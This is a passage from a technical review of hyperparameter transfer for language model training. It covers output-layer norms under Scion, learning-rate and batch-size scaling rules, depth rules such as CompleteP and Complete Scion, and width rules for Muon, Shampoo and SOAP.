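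This curve shows roughly how much the loss rises when the norm is wrong. Suppose the best loss is 4.11, about the lowest in the tuning runs on 8.6 billion tokens, and occurs at a norm of 128. A parabola through that minimum and the starting point then gives a loss of about 4.20 at norms of 64 and 256. Forcing the curve through a distant point could shift the estimated minimum slightly, although the raw data showed the same pattern with more scatter.

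### Where the best runs end

For the proxy, the output layer's RMS-to-infinity norm at the best combination of learning rate and batch size ended at 2^(7.0±0.2), between 111 and 147, for every amount of text. Across different models trained on 8.6 billion tokens, the corresponding norm was 2^(7.4±0.2), between 147 and 194.

The result for width follows almost directly from Scion's design, because each update has the same norm at every width. If the best learning rate also stays the same, the accumulated weights should end at a similar norm. The individual weights are much smaller in wider models, though. At a norm of 128, the longest row of the output matrix has an RMS of 0.5 at width 256 and 0.042 at width 3,072.

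The results for depth and training text are more informative, because the optimizer does not guarantee them. The only established depth-scaling method the models used was shrinking some initial weights. In a separate test with 2, 16 and 64 layers, Filatov and colleagues compared nine combinations of initial scaling and multipliers on each block's contribution. The best learning rate stayed near ¼ for all nine. Leaving the contributions unscaled gave the lowest loss, 3.60 at 64 layers against 3.67 for 1/depth scaling (CompleteP). These runs lasted only 2,048 steps.

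On a plot with logarithmic scales, the norm follows straight segments during training. The slope drops abruptly at a norm of 2⁶ to 2⁷ and changes again at 2⁹ to 2¹⁰, where training becomes erratic. Runs with the same learning rate follow the same curve, whatever their batch size, until the first change of slope. After that, the norm grows more slowly with larger batches. The best runs end close to the first change of slope, but no one has shown whether that is a coincidence.

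### What changes the value

The best norm stays constant within a given training setup, but it can differ greatly between setups:

| Setup | Output norm at the best settings |
|---|---|
| Scion without momentum | about 2⁷ = 128 |
| Adam without momentum | about 2⁷ = 128 |
| Adam with its usual momentum | about 2¹¹ = 2,048 |
| Scion without momentum, no normalization before the output layer | about 2³ = 8 |

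Adam without momentum takes sign updates, which also have a fixed RMS-to-infinity norm, so its agreement with Scion is reasonable. Filatov and colleagues do not explain why momentum raises Adam's value 16-fold.

A likelier explanation for the last row is that, without the normalization step, the hidden vector can have an RMS well above 1, so smaller weights can produce the same logits. In this setup, the models kept normalization only at the input of each attention and feed-forward block, and the output layer's norm still transferred across amounts of text.

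The choice of norm matters less than the study's title suggests, because the RMS-to-RMS norm of the output weights and the 1-to-RMS norm of the embedding weights were also constant at the best settings. This partly answers a possible objection to the RMS-to-infinity norm, that it depends only on the longest of 128,256 rows, which may belong to an unimportant token.

Two ablations use a setup closer to ordinary practice, and both weaken the result. With momentum in Scion, several batch sizes reached almost the same loss and norm. When Filatov and colleagues also lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over the last quarter of training, the loss minimum became very flat. In long runs, final norms that differed by a factor of 4 to 8 gave the same loss. The best norm appeared to drift slightly with more text, but they dismiss this drift because the minimum was so flat. For the same reason,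 a developer who uses a decaying learning rate cannot learn much from missing the target norm by a factor of two.

The best norm was constant when the experiment was repeated on Russian web text. On Thai text, the best norm for the smallest amount of data differed from the others, which may be noise or an effect of early training.

### Why the right norm is not enough

For any amount of text, every batch size can reach a norm of 128 if the learning rate is high enough. Most of these combinations train worse models than the best one, so the norm is at most a necessary condition for the best settings. For D training tokens and batch size B, the learning rate that reaches the target norm follows

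η ∝ B^1.32 · D^(−0.96)

The exponent for D shows how updates accumulate. With a fixed batch size, the number of steps is proportional to D. The learning rate would need to be proportional to 1/√D if the steps were independent, and to 1/D if they kept a constant degree of alignment. The fit is very close to 1/D.

The exponent for B combines two effects. Doubling the batch size while training on the same text halves the number of steps, which alone calls for a learning rate about 1.9 times as high. The norm also grows more slowly with larger batches, which brings the full factor to 2.5.

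The learning rate that gives the lowest loss for each batch size follows a different rule:

η ∝ B^(0.62±0.05) · D^(−0.56±0.05)

Here, doubling the batch size raises the learning rate only 1.5-fold. The best overall setting satisfies both rules, because it has the best learning rate for its batch size and ends at the target norm. The two rules give lines that cross only once on a plot of learning rate against batch size, and setting the two rules equal gives B ∝ D^(0.40/0.70), or about D^0.57.

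Filatov and colleagues also measured the best batch size directly at nine amounts of text and found B ∝ D^(0.45±0.07), which agrees with the crossing point within the uncertainties. They note that the exponents of their first rule are close to 1.5 and −1, and those of the second to ½ and −½. With these rounded values, the lines cross at B ∝ √D and η ∝ D^(−¼).

They call the connection between the constant norm and the scaling rules an open question. The crossing explains part of the connection, since a constant norm and the learning-rate rule together imply the batch-size rule, but it does not explain why the norm should be constant.

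### Rules for learning rate and batch size

Substituting the measured batch rule into the learning-rate rule gives

best B ∝ D^(0.45±0.07) and best η ∝ D^(−0.28±0.07)

A developer who moves from 8.6 to 137 billion tokens, 16 times as much text, would therefore raise the batch size from 128 to about 450 and lower the learning rate by a factor of 2.2. The number of steps would rise from 16,384 to about 75,000. If the batch size had to stay at 128, the learning rate should fall by a factor of 4.7 instead. Close to the best setting, a developer can also raise the batch size a little without affecting the loss much, if the learning rate rises in proportion to the square root of the batch size. This is useful because a larger batch can use more processors.

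Theoretical work from 2026 mostly agrees with these exponents. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* (2026) derives a learning rate proportional to √B/√D and a best batch size proportional to √D. It also lists published measurements of the batch exponent that range from 0.33 to 0.82, so 0.45 is far from settled.

*On the Role of Batch Size in Stochastic Conditional Gradient Methods* (Islamov, Machacek and colleagues, 2026) analyzes Scion-type optimizers with momentum, trained on a fixed amount of text. Increasing the batch size helps when batches are small, because their gradients are noisy. It makes no difference over an intermediate range, and it hurts when batches are very large, because they leave too few steps. The upper end of the intermediate range grows as D^(2/3). The theory assumes that the gradient shrinks no faster than the excess loss, which held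 approximately in a 124-million-parameter model once its loss was below 5.

An upper end of D^(2/3) is compatible with a best batch size that grows as D^0.45. The flat region also matches what Filatov and colleagues saw when they added momentum, though their runs without momentum had a single best batch size.

Measurements on other models suggest that the learning rate should fall faster. *Truncate or Not?* studies transformers that apply the same layers repeatedly. Its October 2026 runs used a variant of Muon and a batch size that grew with the amount of text. The best learning rate fell faster than an exponent of −0.32 predicted, so the final recipe used −0.40. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) questions whether a single power law describes the best learning rate, so extrapolating any of these rules far beyond the measured range is risky.

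### A lower learning rate for the hidden layers

The main experiments used one learning rate for the whole network. Filatov and colleagues also tuned separate rates for the embedding, hidden and output layers of the proxy, trying nine values between 1/256 and 1 for each. With 8.6 billion tokens and a batch size of 128, the best for that amount of text, equal rates did as well as any other combination, within the noise. The loss was most sensitive to the output layer's rate and least sensitive to the embedding's.

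With a batch size of 512, the best ratio of input to hidden to output rates was 1 : 1/8 : 1 for every amount of text. It lowered the loss by up to 6% compared with equal rates. The summary at the end of that section of the paper lists the layers in the wrong order, which would put the reduced rate on the output layer, but the introduction and the plots both show it on the hidden layers. A batch size of 512 is four times the best size for the two smaller amounts of text, so some of the gain may come from correcting a poor batch size.

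The best ratio transfers less well than the learning rate. In *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers*, Pot, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) tested Scion on models that share one matrix between the embedding and output layers, and varied the ratio of that matrix's update size to the hidden layers'. The best ratio was about 1 for a small GPT-style model trained on Shakespeare and between 20 and 40 for one trained on web text. The corresponding ratio for Filatov and colleagues is 8.

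Within one setup, however, the best pair of ratio and learning rate was nearly the same across model sizes. Pot and colleagues found this with three models trained on web text, from 6 layers at width 384 to 24 layers at width 1,536. At the largest size, ratios of 20 and 30 gave losses 0.03% apart. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. It supports tuning the ratio on a small proxy model and copying it to larger models in the same setup, but not using a published value such as 1/8.

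### Using the norm as a check

Logging the output norm takes almost no computation, but the developer first needs a target. To get one, they find the best learning rate and batch size on the proxy and record the norm's final value. The value of 128 is useful only to someone who also trains without momentum and normalizes the output layer's input.

In the larger run, a final norm far from the target suggests that the settings are wrong. Suppose the learning rate is the best one for its batch size. If the norm ends too low, the batch is probably too large, because under the two fitted rules the learning rate needed to reach the target grows faster with batch size than the best learning rate does. If the norm ends too high, the batch is probably too small. A final norm on target does not establish that the settings are good.

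A developer can also estimate the final norm from a short trial, since the norm grows along a straight line on logarithmic scales. But an estimate from early steps will be too high if the run later passes the bend near 2⁶ to 2⁷.

Weight decay also changes the target. With a decay strength of 0.1, the output norm in Filatov and colleagues' test leveled off at 10, the inverse of the decay strength, so such a run cannot reach 128 at any learning rate.

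*Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) proposes a check that needs only a single run and no target from a proxy, whereas the output norm can only be compared with an earlier, well-tuned run. The paper splits the loss into two parts and derives that one of them, which it calls tangential, should make up one third of the total at the best settings. If the share is larger, the developer should raise the batch size or lower the learning rate, and if it is smaller, do the opposite. In the paper's measurements, the share passed through one third at the best settings for every optimizer.

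Another option is to fix the size of the weights so that there is no final norm to predict. Pethick and colleagues report that the best step size and the best cap on the weights both carried over across widths in an image classifier trained with the constrained version of Scion. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization*, Ren, Liu and colleagues hold the Frobenius norm of the weight matrices constant, use Muon, and transfer learning rates across width, depth and training length.

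### How far the result reaches

The study covers models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and training runs of up to 137 billion tokens, but no run combines the two. Only the 69-million-parameter proxy was trained on more than 8.6 billion tokens. Its longest run used about 2,000 tokens per parameter, while the 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on fewer than 7 per parameter. A common guideline is about 20. The experiments did not test increasing model size and training text together, as most real projects do.

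The proxy is also an unusual language model because its embedding and output matrices hold about 66 million of its 69 million parameters, leaving only about 5% in the hidden layers. These matrices still hold about 60% of the parameters in the widest model. The output layer may therefore dominate training here more than it would in a model with many wide hidden layers.

Most of the proxy results come from one random seed. Filatov and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by varying the fitting procedure, so their estimate does not include differences between repeated runs.

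No independent group appears to have tested the value of 2⁷. Pot and colleagues cite the study and agree that the output layer's norm matters, but they do not report the final norm of their best runs. Filatov and colleagues have released norm logs from more than two thousand runs, so others can at least check the analysis. They say they do not know why the best norm stays constant, which norm is relevant, or how an optimizer could use the pattern.

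## Scaling width together with depth and training length

The width rules assume that the number of layers and training steps stays fixed as width grows. Larger models usually have more layers and train on more text. Either change can shift the best learning rate, even when every update has the right norm for its width. A short calculation gives a rule for depth that several groups have tested, but developers still rely mostly on fitted curves for training length.

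### Why the layers' changes add up

In a plain stack of matrices, each layer's output replaces its input, so small changes compound, and the earlier bound of 1.1^ℓ − 1 on the change after ℓ layers reaches 20 at 32 layers. Transformers use residual connections instead. Each attention or feed-forward block reads the hidden vector h, computes a vector F(h) from it, and adds the result back:

new h = h + c·F(h)

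The multiplier c is normally 1. After L blocks, the hidden vector is its initial value plus one term from each block. When the blocks are randomly initialized, these terms are unrelated, so their sum grows as √L. A training step updates every block to reduce the same loss, so the changes in these terms tend to point the same way, and the sum of the changes can grow in proportion to L.

Suppose c = L^(−α). For the initial weights, *MuCon* (2026), a paper on a variant of Muon, calculates that L unrelated terms with variance L^(−2α) sum to a variance of L^(1−2α), which stays bounded only if α is at least ½. The changes from one training step add up to about L·L^(−α) times the size of an update, so the updates have to scale as L^(α−1) to keep this sum bounded. If α were above 1, the updates would have to grow with depth until they were much larger than the weights. Any α from ½ to 1 therefore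 keeps both sums stable, provided the learning rate in the blocks scales as L^(α−1).

To choose within this range, consider a block that applies two matrices, W₁ and then W₂. An update changes the block's matrix W₂W₁ by

ΔW₂·W₁ + W₂·ΔW₁ + ΔW₂·ΔW₁

The first two terms are linear in the updates and the third is a product of them. The table assumes a four-block model with weights of norm 1, block inputs of RMS 1, and updates of norm 0.1. It shows the totals over all blocks if every block's change points in the same direction, ignoring how each change passes through later blocks.

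| Model | c | Update norm | Random initial sum | Linear terms | Product terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 64 blocks, no depth rule | 1 | 0.1 | 8 | 12.8 | 0.64 |
| 64 blocks, α = ½ | 0.25 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| 64 blocks, α = 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

Both rules hold the linear terms at 0.8, but with α = ½ the product terms shrink as 1/√L. Each block of a very deep model then responds almost linearly to its own weights, which is a form of lazy training. Only α = 1 keeps the linear and product terms in balance, but it also makes the random initial blocks contribute less as the model gets deeper.

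Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, call the rule with α = 1 CompleteP. They offer a heuristic argument that the best settings for a shallow model depend on both kinds of terms, so those settings should not suit a deep model that has lost one kind. One sentence of the paper reverses the sign in the learning-rate exponent, but its table and derivation both give L^(α−1).

CompleteP adds little to the width recipe for Adam. Suppose the proxy has width 256 and 4 layers, and the target has width 4,096 and 32 layers. The developer multiplies each block's output by 1/8 and keeps the hidden learning rate at the 0.0000625 that µP prescribes. Because the multiplier also shrinks the gradients inside the blocks, the developer divides their ε by 8 for depth as well as by 16 for width, which lowers it from 10⁻⁸ to about 8 × 10⁻¹¹. With α = ½, the multiplier would be 0.35, the hidden learning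 rate 0.000022, and the learning rate for the normalization gains inside the blocks 0.00035 instead of 0.001.

### Tests of the 1/L rule with AdamW

Dey and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers on 300 million tokens each. The best learning rate and the best scale for the initial weights stayed the same across depths only with α = 1 (CompleteP). Both changed with depth under standard parameterization, µP without a depth rule, and α = ½. When they trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, the loss became much less sensitive to the learning rate, but CompleteP still gave the lowest losses with the rate copied from the two-layer model.

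They also compared shapes at a fixed size of about 1.5 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. The table gives validation losses.

| Shape | µP, no depth rule | α = ½ | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1,984, 32 layers | 2.302 | 2.326 | 2.286 |
| Width 832, 179 layers | 2.386 | 2.417 | 2.330 |

CompleteP saves an estimated 11.8% of the training compute relative to µP for the wider shape and 34.4% for the deeper one. The estimate relies on a curve fitted through only three model sizes. The α = ½ rule did worse than having no depth rule, although it is stable in theory.

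CompleteP mostly makes depth less harmful, and the 179-layer model still did worse than the 32-layer one. *DepthBench* (2026), a comparison of ten residual designs at a fixed parameter count, likewise finds that deeper and narrower shapes do not help standard transformers, which normalize each block's input, or variants that rescale the blocks. There is also some evidence against the rule itself, since leaving the blocks unscaled gave a lower loss than 1/L scaling at 64 layers in the short Scion runs of Filatov and colleagues.

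### Norm conditions for width and depth together

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, restate the depth rule in terms of operator norms, which makes it independent of the optimizer. They study a linear residual network trained for one step on one example. For a block with two matrices, using RMS-to-RMS norms, they require

c·‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

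c·‖ΔW₂‖·‖W₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

c·‖W₂‖·‖ΔW₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

c·‖ΔW₂‖·‖ΔW₁‖ = Θ(1/L)

The constants hidden in Θ do not depend on width or depth. The embedding and output layers lie outside the blocks, so they keep the width-only condition. If the weights have norm Θ(1), the conditions give c = Θ(1/L) and updates of norm Θ(1), which is the CompleteP scaling.

The number of matrices per block matters because the last condition comes from the product term, which is absent when a block has only one matrix. The remaining conditions require c·‖W‖ to be at most of order 1/√L and c·‖ΔW‖ to be Θ(1/L), so α = ½ and α = 1 both satisfy them. This explains why theories built on one-matrix blocks could arrive at α = ½. A third or fourth matrix adds no new condition, because every extra term in the expansion replaces some weights by their updates, and each replacement multiplies the term by ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, which is already Θ(1).

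The argument depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that each kind of update term should be as large as stability allows. A network whose product terms fade is still stable, so the case for α = 1 depends on those terms being useful, which only experiments can show. The second is that changes from different blocks accumulate instead of canceling. If the changes were unrelated, their sum would grow as √L and the 1/L rule would make them smaller than necessary, much as µP's 1/n learning rate is smaller than necessary for updates with random signs.

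For most modern optimizers, the conditions amount to the width rules plus a multiplier of 1/L, because normalizing the update removes the effect of the smaller gradients. SGD does not normalize its updates, and its gradients in the blocks shrink as 1/L, so its learning rate there has to grow in proportion to L.

Zheng and colleagues also determine the width rule for the Muon variant used to train the Kimi models, whose update includes a factor of 0.2·√max(fan-in, fan-out). Its hidden-layer learning rate has to shrink as 1/√n.

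They tested the rules on GPT-2-style models up to 4,096 wide and 256 layers deep, training on 300 million tokens for each learning rate. With the Kimi variant of Muon for the hidden matrices and AdamW for the rest, the best base learning rate was nearly the same across widths, across depths, and when both grew together. Under standard parameterization, it shifted substantially with width but hardly at all with depth. Normalization layers probably hid the problem with depth, because without them, standard parameterization became unstable in deep models while CompleteP remained stable at 256 layers.

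They also compared α = 1 with α = ½. Under α = ½, the best learning rate drifted with depth for both versions of Muon. When they added a third matrix to every block, the best rate under α = ½ again moved upward with depth, so the rule had lowered the learning rate too much. The α = 1 rule transferred in both tests. However, it does not always train the best model. With the optimizer Sophia, standard parameterization reached a lower loss when they retuned it at each size.

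### Complete Scion

Scion's updates have a fixed norm by design, so the arguments for Adam do not apply to it directly. Pot and colleagues derived depth rules for Scion in November 2026 and call the result Complete Scion. They use the multiplier L^(−α), with α from ½ to 1, and a hidden learning rate proportional to L^(α−1). The embedding and output learning rates do not depend on depth.

Pot and colleagues derive the lower limit on α by tracking the squared length of the hidden vector, which grows by a factor of about (1 + L^(−2α))^L from the first block to the last. As L increases, this factor goes to infinity if α is below ½, to about 2.72 if α is ½, and to 1 if α is larger. They then show that each block changes the hidden vector by Θ(1/L) when the learning rate follows the rule. The proof also covers trainable matrices on the residual path, which need a learning rate proportional to 1/L,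 but the main experiments leave that path unchanged.

One test for lazy training compared the true change in a network's hidden vectors after one step with the change predicted by a linear approximation. The network had two matrices per block, and the data were images of handwritten digits. The relative difference shrank as 1/√L with α = ½, as the product-term calculation predicts, but did not shrink with α = 1. Without depth scaling, the network was not lazy, but it diverged at large depth.

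#### Transfer across depth

The main depth test used language models of width 768 with 2 to 32 layers. Each trained on about 2.7 billion tokens of web text, with three random seeds. The best base learning rate was nearly the same at every depth, and it transferred with α = ½ as well as with α = 1. The best rate was ambiguous in the deepest model trained with constrained Scion, where neighboring rates gave losses 0.024% apart for α = 1 and 0.037% apart for α = ½.

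This conflicts with Dey and Zheng's results, where α = ½ failed to transfer. Pot and colleagues used another optimizer and stopped at 32 layers, and their minimum was so flat that a moderate drift would not show. The two exponents differed more clearly in the losses. Only α = 1 gave steadily lower losses as the language model deepened, though that comparison used a single seed.

The image experiments gave less consistent results. In MLP-Mixer, a network that uses only feed-forward layers, the best learning rates on CIFAR-10 mostly aligned across depths. But with α = ½ and constrained Scion, moving the learning rate by one grid step changed the deepest model's loss by 6.3%. For DeiT, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, the best rate with α = 1 did not depend on depth, and the 12-layer model reached 82.3% accuracy.

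#### Transfer across width for constrained Scion

Pethick and colleagues had proved width-independent feature changes only for unconstrained Scion. Pot and colleagues extend the result to the constrained version, assuming that its shrinking of the weights does not cancel the rest of the update. With a learning rate of γ, they prove that the mean squared change in the entries of layer ℓ lies, up to constants, between 2γ² and

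2γ²·(1 + (1 + 2γ²) + … + (1 + 2γ²)^(ℓ−1))

With γ = 0.1, the limits for the third layer are 0.02 and about 0.061, and neither depends on the width. The proof covers batches of one example without momentum, and assumes that weight matrices enlarge their inputs by roughly their full spectral norm. It shows that feature changes stay the same size across widths. This does not determine which learning rate gives the lowest loss, so it does not prove that the best learning rate is independent of width, as Pot and colleagues claim.

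In three-layer models trained on Shakespeare, the best learning rates closely matched across widths. The match was not exact for unconstrained Scion, since two neighboring rates gave losses 2.9% apart in the widest model. Learning rates also transferred for a third version of Scion, which clips the weights' singular values after each step. Only the upper limit could be proved for this version, because clipping can undo a small step entirely.

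#### Tuning the learning rate and radii together

Scion's radii set how far each type of layer moves, and theory does not say how they should scale. Pot and colleagues propose a protocol for models that share one matrix between the embedding and output layers:

1. Apply the width and depth rules, and write the radii of the embedding, hidden and output layers as (a, 1, a).
2. Search over the learning rate and a on a small model.
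3. Train the large model once with the best pair.

They used this procedure to test three model sizes, from 6 layers at width 384 to 24 layers at width 1,536, and the best pair hardly changed. When they varied only depth, two pairs whose learning rates differed by a factor of 2 gave losses 0.06% apart at 24 layers.

The joint test trained models of every size for 5,100 steps. Not counting embeddings, the largest model has about 680 million parameters and was trained on about 4 tokens per parameter, while the smallest was trained on about 250. The test therefore does not cover the usual case in which the amount of training text grows with the model.

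### Muon, Shampoo and SOAP

SOAP, like Muon and Shampoo, works on the whole gradient matrix. It rotates the gradient into a basis that Shampoo identifies and applies Adam there. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, derived width and depth rules for all three optimizers. The table gives the learning-rate factors for a square hidden matrix of width n when every block has a multiplier of 1/L.

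| Optimizer | Width factor | Depth factor |
|---|---|---|
| Muon | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo, original exponents | 1 | 1 |
| Shampoo, larger exponents | 1 | 1/L |
| Shampoo, original exponents, fixed-size blocks | 1/n | 1 |
| SOAP | 1 | 1 |
| SOAP, fixed-size blocks | 1/n | 1 |

Shampoo raises its two matrices to the negatives of the exponents in the table. The original exponents sum to ½, which cancels the size of the gradient. Later versions use exponents that sum to 1, which overcorrects. When the gradient shrinks as 1/L, the update grows as L, so the learning rate has to be lowered to compensate.

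The other complication is blocking, which saves memory and computation by cutting the gradient matrix into tiles and transforming each one separately. With tiles of width 512, a matrix of width 512 is one tile, and a matrix of width 2,048 is 16 tiles. Under the original exponents, the learning rate then has to fall by a factor of √16 = 4 between the two widths. With one weight per tile, Shampoo turns into Adam, and the learning rate scales as 1/n, as it does for Adam.

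#### Where the width rules fail

Qiu and colleagues tested the width rules on transformers with widths from 128 to 4,096. When they reused the best learning rate from the narrowest model, the rules gave better results than a constant learning rate for every optimizer, but some optimal learning rates still shifted with width.

The drift affected optimizers that first transform the gradient matrix and then rescale its entries to a typical size of 1, such as Shampoo with its step size taken from Adam. Rescaling fixes the Frobenius norm, while the width rule assumes that the update has only a few important directions. Matrix methods strengthen the weak directions, so late in training the number of important directions grew with width. The spectral norm therefore grew more slowly with width than the rule assumes, the updates became too small in wide models, and the best base rate rose to compensate.

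SOAP failed the coordinate check within the first ten steps. In the infinite-width limit, its rotated gradient has only a few nonzero entries, but at realistic widths and batch sizes it is dense.

Two remedies worked. The first applied the transformation to tiles of fixed width 128, so it acted on matrices of the same size at every width, and the best learning rates stabilized. The second measured the spectral norm of each update by power iteration and rescaled the update to the desired norm. It transferred as well as µP or better and takes only two matrix-vector products per layer at each step. This is direct evidence that the operator norm is the quantity to control, since the same 1/n rule failed when it relied on an assumption about the norm instead of a measurement.

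For depth, they copied the best learning rate from 3-layer models to models with up to 192 layers. The best rate shifted less with depth than with width even under standard parameterization, but the 1/L rule gave consistently lower losses for all the optimizers.

#### What wrong scaling does to a comparison of optimizers

Some earlier studies found that Muon needs half as much compute as AdamW, while others found that its advantage shrank to about 10% for models of 1.2 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues suspected that the hyperparameters had been scaled badly. Small errors matter because loss falls so slowly with compute that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in compute.

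In one study, each optimizer was tuned on a 190-million-parameter model and its settings were scaled up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the right scaling rules, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW. With constant settings, the advantage disappeared quickly as the models grew. Giving Muon the 1/n learning rate that suits AdamW cut its advantage to below 1.1 times at the largest size. These figures exclude the optimizer's own compute.

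The best weight decay, measured as the fraction of the weights removed at each step, shrank as 1/n for all the optimizers. Kosson and colleagues got stable learning rates by keeping that fraction constant, but they trained every width for the same number of steps. Qiu and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, so wider models trained longer, and a weaker decay lets the weights average over a similar share of a longer run. When they instead held total compute fixed across model sizes, a constant fraction worked best. These results suggest that the best decay weakens because of longer training, not greater width.

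### Carrying settings to longer runs

At a fixed batch size, the best learning rate falls as training gets longer, and no well-tested theory predicts how fast. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that it scales as about 1/√k when the number of steps grows by a factor of k. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) tested the same exponent of ½ on transformers that keep their vectors at a fixed length, found it too large, and used ⅓ instead. For a run 16 times as long, these rules multiply the learning rate by 0.25 and 0.40. That difference is less than one step on many search grids, but for a run 1,000 times as long, the two learning rates differ by more than a factor of three.

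Learning rate transfer seems to depend more on the number of training steps than on the number of tokens. In the 2025 paper, the learning rate transferred almost perfectly when the extra tokens came only from larger batches. *Deriving Hyperparameter Scaling Laws via Modern Optimization Theory* gives different transfer rules depending on whether developers retune batch size and momentum for the long run, so an exponent copied from another project can be wrong if that project handled those two settings differently.

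Weight decay needs its own correction, for which there is even less evidence. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) combines the fits of two earlier studies to scale the learning rate as k^(−0.32) and the decay strength of matrix weights as k^(−0.16). The paper says this combination has not been shown to be the best.

The effects of width and training length on the best learning rate may be separable. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) trained two mixture-of-experts models on up to 100 billion tokens, one with 1.8 billion active parameters and one twice as wide with 3.8 billion. The best learning rate fell slightly as the token budget grew, but at each budget it was nearly the same for both models. A developer could therefore measure the decline on the narrow model and apply it to the wide one, if long runs on the narrow model are feasible.

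Copying the settings unchanged sometimes works too. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) tuned a model with 38 million active parameters on 1 billion tokens and reused its settings for longer runs of larger models at the same batch size. Training was stable, and a model with 124 million active parameters matched a well-known dense baseline of that size. The experiment does not show how much a lower learning rate would have helped.

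Qiu and colleagues also needed no correction for training length between widths 256 and 2,048, although they trained larger models on more text. The best learning rate for the narrowest model was nearly optimal for the widest. At those sizes, the amount of text grows roughly in proportion to width, so the exponent of ⅓ predicts that the best rate should only halve over that range. A loss that is nearly flat around the best rate would hide a change that small. For models more than ten times as wide as the proxy, they recommend measuring how the best rate drifts and fitting a correction on top of µP.
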